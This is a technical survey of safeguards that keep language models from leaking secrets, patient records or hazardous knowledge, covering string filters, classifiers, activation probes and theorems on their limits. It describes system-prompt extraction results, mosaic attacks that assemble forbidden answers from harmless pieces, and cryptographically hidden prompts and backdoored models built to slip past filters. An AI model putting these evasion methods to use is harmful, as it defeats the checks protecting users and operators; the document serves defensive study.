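# Stopping a language model from disclosing specific information: string filters, classifiers and activation-level controls

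## What is being protected and where a check can sit

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build these models into customer service, coding tools and medical administration, and give them material that outsiders should not get, such as passwords, internal instructions and customer files. The models also hold knowledge from their training, a little of which could be dangerous if misused. Developers add safeguards to keep particular information out of the answers. A string filter looks for listed words or patterns in the text. A text classifier is a separate model that reads the text and produces a score used to decide whether to block it. Other methods work on the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while producing each word.

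The simplest safeguard is to instruct the model not to disclose the information. Developers put this instruction in the system prompt, the text that an application places before every conversation and normally hides from the user, but it works poorly. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms, and 1,064 disclosed their system prompts. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction against disclosing them. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, placed a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models, with orders never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher extracted the code from 296 of them. The other 67 were not shown to resist, because the team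 had not finished testing 50 and had discarded 17. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, say in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough either.

A hypothetical clinic illustrates what the added safeguards have to handle. The clinic offers an assistant to its staff, its patients and the insurers it bills. The developers have put a database key in the system prompt so the assistant can look up information. Patient records enter the conversation when someone asks about them. Because the assistant runs on a general-purpose model, it can also answer chemistry questions, a use the clinic did not consider when buying it.

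### Three kinds of protected information

The database key is a fixed string that the operator knows in advance, so a computer can compare it with anything the assistant is about to send. Yang and colleagues found credentials of this sort in 1.6% of the leaked prompts they examined; the prompt of one popular travel-planning application contained the key to a mapping service. Exact comparison can miss altered copies, however. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts near-verbatim and semantically equivalent versions of a system prompt as leaks too, whether they come out in one reply or over several. The problem is narrower for a key because a thief needs the exact characters, but the assistant can still leak them in a form from which they can be rebuilt.

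It is better to keep the key away from the model. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software-security organisation, recommends this and advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. In the clinic, a separate program would hold the key and run the database query, so no filter would have to guard the key.

Patient records are harder, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives it. A patient's neurologist should see a diagnosis of epilepsy, but an insurer's agent should not, even though the agent may properly ask for the policy number in the same conversation. The usual account of this is contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of its setting, such as medicine or education. Nissenbaum (2004) introduced it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to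 explain what is wrong with public surveillance. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five parameters that a norm must specify: the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes (with consent, in confidence, by order of a court). A pattern that recognises a diagnosis identifies only one of these, the type of information.

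Refusing to share information can also be a failure. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had pairs of language models play a person who holds private information and a person who asks for it. The holder should refuse in three of the four kinds of scenario, but should share in the fourth, where the rightful recipient needs the information. A holder that always refused would be right in the first three kinds and wrong every time in the fourth. In the baseline runs, the holder made no mistakes in the scenarios at either extreme. Improper sharing was most common when a real process required the information but the wrong person asked for it, such as when a fellow student requests the bank details that the billing office needs for a refund.

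*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work out who should be allowed to read a document. The test used 105 synthetic documents, most of them clinical, and 24 fictional people who might request them. Seven model configurations labelled each document. They matched the reference sensitivity category on 78% to 86% of documents, but matched the reference list of roles allowed to read the document on only 23% to 80%. A single annotator wrote the reference labels, so part of that gap may be reasonable disagreement. The models' inconsistency is harder to attribute to the annotator. When the researchers repeated the identical labelling request five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed. Their explanation is that a document's content does not determine who may read it. Somebody has to decide, and a model that has only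 the document can at most guess the decision.

They recommend placing a fixed gate in front of the model to check the requester's role and relationship to the patient against a label that an accountable person has approved. This works because a model cannot disclose a record it never received, but the gate does not control what the assistant does later with a record it rightly holds. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) adds a more basic reservation, that fixed rules drawn from statutes or surveys do not cover everything contextual integrity requires.

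A language model stores hazardous technical knowledge in its weights, the numbers fixed in training, so restricting access to files cannot withhold it. A dangerous answer can take any phrasing in any language, or be split into parts that each look harmless, and there are proofs that some filtering of such answers is impossible in principle. Legitimate and dangerous questions can also draw on the same chemistry. A nurse may ask a clinic's assistant how organophosphate pesticides poison the body and which drug reverses the effect, while someone else asks how to produce a related compound that kills people. Kramár and colleagues found a similar overlap in computer security, where requests for help with an attack closely resemble ordinary defensive work. Their test data for false alarms include requests to explain how a well-known historical breach happened.

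### From prompt to screen

Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant about the potassium value in her last blood test. The application joins the system prompt, the record it has fetched, the conversation so far and her question into one text. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's vector, using the vectors of the tokens before it. These intermediate vectors are the activations. The model uses the last token's vector from the last layer to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The program picks a token, say "Your", according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next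 one. Meanwhile, the application converts the tokens back into text and streams it to the patient's screen, usually before the answer is complete.

| Point in the path | What a check has to work with there | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model runs | The requester's role, the records requested, the text of the prompt | Access gates; string filters and text classifiers on the prompt |
| Inside the layers | Activations for every token so far | Probes, which read them; suppression, which alters them |
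| Next-token scores | One number per vocabulary entry | Rules that forbid listed tokens |
| After decoding | The text of the answer, with or without the prompt | String filters; text classifiers; exchange classifiers |

An exchange classifier, in the last row, is a text classifier that evaluates an answer together with its prompt. The prompt matters when the answer looks harmless by itself, as with "yes, the second one".

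If the application streams its answer word by word, a check in that last row can cut the answer short but cannot take back what the reader has already seen. If the application holds text back to check it first, the reader has to wait. A string filter needs to hold back only text that could be the beginning of a listed string, which for a database key is a few dozen characters. A classifier looking for a dangerous procedure may need several sentences before it can recognise one. Checks on the prompt avoid this problem, but they have to predict what the answer will contain.

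### Reading activations and altering them

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which it reads without changing. Kramár and colleagues use activations from a layer in the middle of the model. If the probe's score for a prompt exceeds a threshold, the system can stop before writing an answer. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own.

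Activation-level suppression changes the model's activations, or trains the model to change them, so that certain information does not reach the output. An engineer may add or subtract a direction (a steering vector), or switch off individual features identified by a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations in terms of a few active components. The model does not have to stop generating text and can continue from the altered activations.

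The phrase "representation-level veto" can cover both activation probes and steering, which share a common basis. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) builds a privacy probe on the theory that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and cites work showing that the same direction can be used for both detection and steering. Only the probe vetoes anything, though, and the two methods fail in different ways.

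A probe can err by scoring a forbidden request too low, so that the model answers in full, or by scoring a legitimate one too high, so that the user gets a refusal. In both cases, the operator can log the score and compare it with the threshold. A routine model update can cause either error, because the new version's activations differ while the old threshold stays in place. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a probe as failing closed when its false alarms at least double after an update, and as failing open when they fall to half or less. Fewer false alarms can signal a failure because the same drop in scores can let real attacks through.

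Suppression produces no verdict, so there may be nothing to log. If it is too weak, or if the model also represents the information in another way, the model still discloses the information. If it is too strong, the model also answers related questions less well. The nurse who asks about organophosphate poisoning might then get a fluent answer with a vague or wrong dose, and no sign that the answer had been altered. That is worse for her than a refusal, after which she would at least know to look elsewhere. An operator has to compare answers with and without the intervention to find such errors, because counting blocked requests will not reveal them.

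### Four measures

The bypass rate is the share of attempts at a forbidden disclosure that a safeguard fails to stop. If testers try 200 times to get the clinic's key and receive it 14 times, the rate is 7% on that test set. Das and Fioretto instead count the hostile conversations that their filter never flags, including any in which the model would have refused to disclose anything.

Collateral degradation is the harm a safeguard does to legitimate use. Part of it is wrongful blocking, measured by the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate exchanges that the safeguard flags. The rest is worse answers to users who were not blocked. Yang and colleagues compared existing defences for system prompts. They found that added instructions left applications usable but gave limited protection, while output checks and learned replacements for the prompt protected better but made the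 applications less useful.

Delay and computation need separate figures for ordinary and blocked requests. In Das and Fioretto's insurance scenario, an unguarded model took 6.03 seconds on average to answer. Their probe added less than a tenth of a millisecond, and Llama Guard 4, a text classifier, added about 0.38 seconds. Llama Guard was faster on blocked requests, interrupting after 0.55 seconds compared with 0.63 for the probe, because the probe has to wait until the larger model has processed the prompt. The figure for ordinary requests matters far more where attacks are rare.

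Auditability is how far users, operators and outsiders can establish what a safeguard did and why. OWASP says critical controls should be deterministic and auditable, and considers language models unsuited to that at present. The gate that Thornton and colleagues built meets this standard because it returns each decision with the rule behind it and always decides identical requests the same way. When they substituted labels written by models, they could trace every wrongful release to a single field of the label. An operator can likewise check a string filter's decision by rerunning the filter against its list. A probe gives a score but no reasons. A patient who receives a refusal from the clinic's assistant may not even learn which kind of check produced it.

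### Why false positives dominate

Suppose the clinic's software supplier handles one million exchanges across many clinics, and users seek something harmful in ten of those exchanges. A safeguard with a false positive rate of 0.05% would wrongly block 0.0005 × 999,990 exchanges, or about 500. Even if it also caught all ten harmful ones, 98% of the exchanges it blocked would be harmless.

If the supplier halved the safeguard's false positive rate, it would wrongly block 250 fewer people. Halving the bypass rate from 20% to 10% would stop one more harmful exchange. At a false positive rate of 1%, which researchers often treat as strict, the safeguard would block about 10,000 legitimate exchanges, and at 5% about 50,000.

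But one disclosure can do far more harm than one wrongful refusal. If the safeguard stops nine of the ten harmful exchanges and blocks 500 legitimate ones, it does more good than harm if a disclosure is more than about 56 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Disclosing how to make a nerve agent is easily that bad and disclosing a receptionist's work telephone number is not, which is a reason to set separate thresholds for separate kinds of information. Kramár and colleagues made a similar judgement explicit when they chose thresholds, giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. They gave less weight to a false alarm on harmless questions about security, which are rarer and harder to tell apart from attacks, than to a missed attack.

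### When two bypass rates can be compared

Any detector can reach a bypass rate of zero by flagging everything. In one test by Das and Fioretto, on single prompts in a synthetic insurance scenario, Llama Guard and their own probe both had a bypass rate of zero. But Llama Guard also flagged about 76% of the legitimate prompts, which made it unusable, while the probe flagged none of them.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the cutoff, so a fair comparison first sets each detector to the same false positive rate. Summary statistics cannot replace this step. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares its classifier with a DeepSeek model on harmful requests. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct, are nearly equal at 88.8% and 88.5%. When each cutoff is set to flag at most 5% of safe items, the paper's classifier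 catches 78.6% of harmful requests and the DeepSeek model catches 46.6%.

The legitimate traffic has to be the same too. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds that flagged 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector that reads activations flagged between 12% and 27% of the real prompts, depending on the model. An operator relying on the curated figure would expect 50,000 wrongful blocks per million prompts and get at least twice as many.

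In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken much current practice in comparing attack success rates to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Two attack success rates can be compared only if the goals, conditions and criteria for success are the same, and if the judge applying those criteria is reliable. The number of attempts is easy to overlook. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker allowed 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, so a study could report either 2% or 64% for the same safeguard.

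A monitor can also have a high detection rate yet prevent very little, if it mostly catches requests that the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measures detection on 105 requests that the model did answer.

The two leak rates for system prompts, 82% from Serpa and colleagues and 89% from Yang and colleagues, are not directly comparable because the teams counted leaks differently. Serpa's team counted a model if the exact code appeared even once, however many attempts it took. Yang's team counted an application if its developer confirmed the leak, or if the same query produced consistent content in at least seven runs out of ten and two reviewers agreed. A model that leaked the code once in a hundred attempts would count under the first rule but almost certainly not under the second.

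## Mathematical limits on filtering

Leak rates like these describe particular systems under particular tests. Some researchers have tried to prove more generally that no filter of a certain kind can work, however much its developers improve it. Each proof specifies what the filter receives, how long it may run and what counts as a leak. These choices determine how far the result applies to a real safeguard.

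### Text that a model can re-express

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic rules from semantic ones. Syntactic rules restrict the characters in a text, for instance by banning a list of words. Semantic rules restrict what the text means, for instance by banning explanations of how to commit tax fraud. String filters enforce syntactic rules, and developers use text classifiers to approximate semantic ones.

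Their impossibility theorem covers semantic rules and assumes a condition they call invariance. Let g be a reversible mapping from texts to texts, with inverse g⁻¹. Invariance means that if a filter must block a text x, it must also block g(x) whenever the recipient has g⁻¹ and can therefore recover x. This is reasonable, since a diagnosis translated into French is still a disclosure to an insurer who reads French. The theorem also assumes that the model can apply any mapping the user describes to its own answer before writing it out.

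Suppose the filter permits some texts up to a maximum length and blocks others. Take any permitted text a and any blocked text b. Some reversible mapping turns b into a, so the model could have produced a by starting from b, and the recipient may have the inverse mapping. By invariance, the filter must then block a. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so the filter must permit either all texts up to that length or none.

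The argument assumes a strict filter that must block anything that might be a disguised secret. Someone who has a mapping from "good morning" to the clinic's database key already has the key. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a mapping is useful only if an attacker can choose it without knowing the secret. Encryption provides such mappings, but encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, which a filter could block. The researchers also concede that the models of 2023 made too many mistakes to apply every mapping, though this limitation matters less for assistants that can run code.

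This theorem does not apply to an exchange classifier, because the classifier has access to the prompt, which may contain the user's description of the mapping. Glukhov and colleagues argue that such a classifier has a different limit. A prompt can contain a program, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide from the text of an arbitrary program how that program will behave. Strictly, Rice's theorem applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory.

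### Permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one

A filter can judge every answer correctly and still fail to protect the information. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mosaic prompt, in which a user asks for harmless components in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. The filter checks each conversation separately, so it cannot detect what the pieces are for. Even a filter that permits only two different answers lets one bit of information through per conversation. If the model cooperated and nothing screened the prompts, a user could extract a random 128-bit key in 128 conversations.

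To learn withheld text from its parts, a user has to know how they fit together, and the parts have to be informative. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet discloses nothing, because a user who can put them in the right order already knows the text.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a series of answers helps an adversary. If the adversary's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question rises from p₀ to p₁, the leakage is p₁ log(p₁/p₀). With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the adversary still considers the correct answer very unlikely.

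The measure was tested on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a text classifier, Llama Guard 3, had flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model questioned a larger one while the classifier screened both prompts and answers. On chemistry, one attacking model gained 0.38 by asking harmless-looking component questions and 0.16 by using a standard method of getting a forbidden answer directly. Of about six exchanges per attack, the classifier flagged an average of 0.11 with component questions and 0.58 with the standard method. A second attacking model also gained more from component questions on chemistry (0.48 against 0.32), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

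A filter can limit this leakage, but it makes the model less useful. If the limit is ε per exchange, the total over k exchanges is at most kε, plus a further term if the answers depend on one another in certain ways. One filter that meets the limit returns each answer with probability ε/L, where L is the leakage from the most revealing possible exchange, and otherwise returns nothing. If the clinic tolerated a total of 0.5 over 50 independent questions, ε would be 0.01. With L at 0.5, the filter would answer 2% of the questions it applied to. Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper bound on what legitimate users can learn through any filter that meets such a limit. The bound is low when those users want to know the same things as the adversary.

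### Filters that lack the model's time, weights or keys

A filter that refuses gibberish would still miss a forbidden request hidden in ordinary-looking text. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, requests can be hidden this way. They published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

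In the first theorem, the filter receives the prompt and must either reject it or pass it to the model. The filter's developers may train it on any data and query the model as often as they like, but once deployed, the filter cannot access the model's weights and runs much faster than the model. It must also pass nearly all the prompts that ordinary users write.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set and slow to solve. The setter picks two large primes p and q, multiplies them to get n, and asks for r^(2^t) mod n, where r is a random number. Anyone without p and q is believed to need about t squarings, one after another, so extra processors do not help. The setter can reduce the exponent modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) and finish in far fewer steps.

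An adversary encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. A specially constructed model recovers those choices, solves the puzzle and answers the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can barely do better than chance at telling this prompt from an innocent one. On innocent prompts, the constructed model almost always behaves exactly like an unmodified one, so routine testing would be unlikely to expose it.

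The formal bound covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and t a trillion, t^ε would be a million. Ball and colleagues take the result as a warning about commercial filters, which are usually much smaller than the models they guard. But the theorem does not cover a filter that always does a hundredth of the model's work, because it requires the filter's share of the work to shrink as t grows.

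In two variants of the attack, the model holds a secret key, and the attacker has either the same key or a matching public key. These variants defeat any filter that runs in polynomial time, even one that takes longer to run than the model, because the filter lacks the secret key. However, the proof requires a model built to cooperate with attackers.

The theorem on output filters allows a stronger filter, which receives both prompt and answer, as an exchange classifier does, and may run for longer than the model. The theorem defines harm by a measure of what the answer would eventually do in the world. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this measure, and it may take far longer to compute than either can run. For every model, there exist a modified model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the modified model's harmful answers from the original's harmless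 ones. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a difficult case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

### Rules that an algorithm can decide

Ball and colleagues ask what a filter can do in limited time. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, set no time limit and ask which rules an algorithm could enforce without error. They treat a rule as a fixed set of forbidden texts. A guard is any computable function that takes a prompt and an output and decides whether to block the output. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and no permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given text is forbidden.

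If a rule is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can decide whether a given text breaks the rule by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce the text and checking whether the guard blocks it. If a rule is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

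| Rule | Can an algorithm decide every case? |
|---|---|
| The text contains a listed phrase or pattern | Yes, in one pass through the text |
| The text states a falsehood of arithmetic | No |
| The text is a program that will at some point take a harmful action | No |
| The text is a program that will take a harmful action within a fixed number of steps | Yes, by running it for that long |
| The text will lead a perfectly obedient recipient, with unlimited time and memory, to a harmful action | No |
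| Any rule, for texts up to a fixed length | Yes, but for an undecidable rule no general method constructs the algorithm from the length |

The third row follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Appending a harmful action to any program creates a new program that does harm if and only if the original finishes. A perfect detector of harmful programs could therefore decide whether any program finishes.

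Real models have a maximum output length, so the last row applies to them and an exact guard exists in principle. That guard may be only an extremely long list, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 sequences of 100 tokens. Glukhov and colleagues obtained an impossibility result for texts of limited length because their rule depends on what the recipient can decode, whereas the forbidden set here is fixed in advance.

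Whether a rule can be enforced sometimes depends on where in the system it is checked. No algorithm can tell, for every program, from its text alone whether it will ever delete a patient's file. But a monitor that observes every action of the running program, and can stop any of them, can block the deletion when the program attempts it.

### Whether the theorems cover checks on activations

Glukhov and colleagues did not consider methods based on a model's internal representations, and add only that guarantees for such methods could be hard to establish. Their theorem on re-expressed text assumes that the filter has no access to the mapping. That assumption does not hold for a probe, because the model has to process the mapping, and often the forbidden content too, to produce its answer. Either could leave a trace in the activations, but only experiments can show whether a probe would detect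 it. The mosaic argument does apply to a probe that scores one conversation at a time, because the same words typed into the same model produce the same activations whether they come from an attacker or a nurse.

Ball and colleagues assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so their results do not cover filters that read activations. The model they construct spends the time needed to unlock the hidden request, and a probe reading its activations might find the result without repeating the work. They conclude that filtering requires computation comparable to the model's own and access to its architecture and weights, and that government auditors should therefore have this access. They prove that weaker filters fail in the worst case, but not that a filter with this computation and access would succeed.

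An older result suggests that full access to a model does not guarantee that a defender can detect misbehaviour. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on one randomly chosen input and almost nowhere else. The defender receives the complete description of the function and a single input, and must say whether that input is the trigger. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do this for every function that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. For simpler classes of function an efficient defence exists, and for small decision trees with uniformly random inputs it takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. The attacker in this game can rewrite the function, unlike someone typing prompts to a clinic's assistant. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why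 Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, claims a cryptographic limit on probes when a model's harmful behaviour depends on a pseudorandom function, meaning one whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. It is only a hypothesis that ordinary training pushes models towards such complicated triggers.

The decidability theorem covers probes, although Amer and colleagues discuss them only as a source of evidence about particular systems. An algorithm can compute a model's activations from the prompt and the random choices made during generation, so it can also compute a probe's output. The proof still works if the filter receives those random choices, because the search can look for them along with the prompt. Access to activations may save a filter a long computation, but it cannot help the filter decide an undecidable question.

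Activation-level suppression changes the model instead of judging its output, and another of their theorems applies to it. For some undecidable rules, including the rule against programs that will do harm, any model that produces only permitted texts must fail to produce infinitely many permitted ones. Every model with a length limit already leaves out infinitely many permitted texts, and the theorem does not show whether the missing texts would have been useful.

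### Why a worst case gives no bypass rate

Ball and colleagues prove that some model, given some prompts, defeats every sufficiently fast filter. They describe their constructed model's behaviour as contrived, and the proof does not mean that anyone will build such a model or that ordinary attackers will find such prompts for an existing one. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), which presents an impossibility result about testing models, includes the same caveat that its worst-case models do not imply that typical trained models behave that way.

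The theorem doesn't help in choosing between small filters, but their measured performance differs widely. When Ball and colleagues tested two of them on 1,097 known attack prompts, Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%.

Infinitely many errors can also have a negligible combined probability. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs, and any δ above zero, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks a permitted one with probability less than δ. This guard allows a finite list of likely permitted outputs and blocks everything else. So the theorem sets no minimum average error on ordinary traffic, even when the rule is undecidable.

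A guard with a low average error rate on ordinary traffic can still fail often against attackers, who choose their prompts to get past it. Amer and colleagues give ασλ as a lower bound on the expected loss per use, where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss such an output causes. If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker and σ is 10%, the expected loss is at least λ per million uses. The theorems don't give values for α, σ or λ. Red-teaming can estimate σ for the attackers who take part, and live traffic can provide a rough estimate of α.

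Contrived constructions can still lead to real attacks. Ball and colleagues cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, which exploited a flaw that specialists had regarded as a theoretical edge case. They also report that other researchers turned the idea behind their own proof into an attack that worked on several commercial chatbots.

### The clinic's key and its chemistry answers

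A string filter can determine without error whether a finished answer contains the clinic's key verbatim. But no filter that checks only the answer can determine whether it conveys the key in another form if the user may have a mapping for decoding it that the filter lacks. A classifier that checks both the prompt and the answer can look for instructions to transform the key, though in the worst case it will miss some of them if it is weaker than the language model.

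The clinic has several remedies that do not depend on recognising a disguised key. It can keep the key out of the model altogether. The database can check where each connection comes from and reject any that does not come from the clinic's own server. The clinic can also replace the key regularly, which makes any bits that have already leaked useless.

The clinic's main difficulty with the chemistry answers is that nobody has specified which ones are forbidden. Undecidability is a lesser obstacle, because the assistant's answers have a maximum length and the people who read them don't follow instructions perfectly. Amer and colleagues say of their result on recipients, "It is not a theorem about persuasion." A chemist would recognise a published synthesis of a nerve agent, so the theorem on output filters has little bearing on that case. It is more relevant to an answer describing a new compound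 whose toxicity nobody has measured.

The mosaic argument applies most directly here. The answer to the nurse's question about how organophosphates act on the body could form part of an attacker's project, and a leakage limit strict enough to stop that project would also withhold answers from her. An attacker can ask in the same words she does, and a filter that has only the conversation must treat identical requests alike. The clinic can check that she is on its staff, but the operator of a public chatbot usually has no comparable record of its users.

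## Experiments on string and pattern filters

The clinic's string filter needs only one entry in its list, the database key. It searches every answer for the key and, if it finds a match, blocks the answer or removes the key. The search takes a tiny fraction of a second, but it misses a copy with one character changed. Developers therefore widen the match, which risks catching more harmless text.

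### Matching strings and patterns

A filter can catch more variants of a listed string by normalising the text, which means converting both the string and the answer to a common form before comparing them. For instance, the program can put all letters in lower case and delete spaces. A key printed with a space after every fourth character would then still match. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, normalise whitespace, punctuation and case before they search for copied passages.

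How often a filter blocks harmless text depends on what is on the list. No ordinary sentence resembles a random key of 40 characters, but a short name can match by accident. Suppose the clinic also lists the surname of a patient called Mayo. With the spaces deleted, "symptoms may occur" contains "mayo", so the filter blocks a routine warning about side effects. Even without normalisation, listing a name blocks text about everyone who shares it, as ChatGPT users found with a few names that OpenAI had blocked.

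The clinic cannot list every card number that a patient might type into the chat. For such data, developers use regular expressions, which describe the form of a string instead of its exact content. A simple one for card numbers matches any 16 digits with an optional space or hyphen between them. Invoice and parcel numbers can have the same form, so a filter may add an arithmetic check. Card issuers choose the last digit to make a particular sum a multiple of ten. To compute this sum, the filter doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. Only one random number in ten passes, so the check removes about 90% of accidental matches without losing any correctly typed card numbers.

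Patterns suit information with a standard format, such as card numbers or API keys with a fixed prefix. A diagnosis has no such format, and a pattern matches the same text regardless of who will receive it.

### Checking an answer while it streams

When an application streams its answer, the filter must hold back any text that could still be the beginning of the key. For a key of L characters, the filter holds back at most L − 1 characters, because one more would complete the match.

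Suppose the key has 40 characters, an average token has four, and the model writes 50 tokens per second. The filter holds back up to 39 characters, or about ten tokens, so the patient's screen runs about 0.2 seconds behind the model. This lag doesn't grow with the length of the answer. It would be about 0.75 seconds for a listed passage of 150 characters.

A filter can avoid most of the lag by holding text back only while the latest characters match the beginning of the key. If the key begins with "q7", an answer about potassium will hardly ever pause. If the filter normalises text before matching, L counts only the characters left after normalisation, and the filter also has to hold back any spaces and punctuation between them.

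This buffer still fails if the answer ends after 39 of the 40 characters, because the match is never complete and a filter that searches only for the whole key will release all 39. The clinic can instead list every 12-character piece of the key, which makes 29 entries. The filter then needs to hold back only 11 characters, and it never releases more than 11 consecutive characters of the key. Twelve random characters almost never appear in ordinary text, so the shorter entries will almost never block legitimate answers.

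### Refusing to complete a listed sequence

A filter can also act on the next-token scores, before the model produces the text. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a filter, MemFree, to stop models from reciting their training data. Before accepting a token, MemFree checks whether that token and the nine before it form a sequence on a list. If they do, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model uses another, so the answer continues without ever containing a complete listed sequence.

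The older approach was to check the finished answer and run the model again if the answer contained a match. Ippolito and colleagues point out that this can leave the user with no answer when the model assigns a very high probability to the memorised text.

MemFree needs the model's scores, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a clinic cannot use it with a model rented through a service that returns only text. The same characters can also divide into tokens in more than one way, so a list of token sequences may miss a string that a character search would find. A filter on ten-token sequences also does not protect a six-token password. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which uses MemFree as a baseline, tries sequences as short as three tokens, but sequences that short include many ordinary phrases.

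### Lists with a billion entries

Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter to check text against the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes on which the tested models had trained. A Bloom filter is a compact lookup table that never misses a listed entry but sometimes reports a match for an unlisted one. They used it because storing and searching the full collection would be slow.

The table is a row of m bits, all zero at first. Each of k hash functions maps a sequence to a position in the row. To add a sequence, the program sets the bits at its k positions to one. To look up a sequence, the program checks the bits at its k positions and reports a match if all are one. It wrongly reports a match for an unlisted sequence if listed sequences have set all of those bits.

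After n entries, the program has set bits kn times, and the chance that any given bit is still zero is about e^(−kn/m). The rate of false matches is therefore about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k. With ten bits per entry (m/n = 10) and seven hash functions (k = 7), e^(−0.7) is about 0.497, so the filter falsely matches about 0.503^7, or 0.8%, of unlisted sequences. At one lookup per token, that is about four false matches in a 500-token answer.

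In MemFree a false match usually does little harm, because the model uses its second choice of token instead. But if a filter blocked the whole answer at any match, only about one harmless 500-token answer in 60 would get through. More memory solves this. Each entry needs −ln f / (ln 2)² bits, where f is the acceptable rate of false matches. To allow one false match in a thousand 500-token answers, f must be two in a million, which takes about 27 bits per entry and 19 hash functions.

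Zhang and colleagues solve the problem of false matches by requiring several matches in a row. Their Bloom filter contains every 25-character sequence from the protected texts, so a copied passage of 50 characters produces 26 successive matches, while false matches almost never occur in a run that long.

Ippolito and colleagues saved space by listing only the ten-token sequences that occur at least ten times in the Pile, since models are most likely to memorise repeated text. Their table took up 1.6 gigabytes, enough for roughly 1.3 billion entries at a false match rate of about 1%. Listing every ten-token sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. One processor core performed 10,000 lookups in 49.8 milliseconds, so 500 lookups would add about 2.5 milliseconds to an answer.

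### How much near-verbatim text remained

In their main experiment, Ippolito and colleagues gave models the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and compared the next 50 tokens the models generated with the original. Without a filter, the largest model, with six billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly. With MemFree, it reproduced four exactly. All four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they were not on the filter's list.

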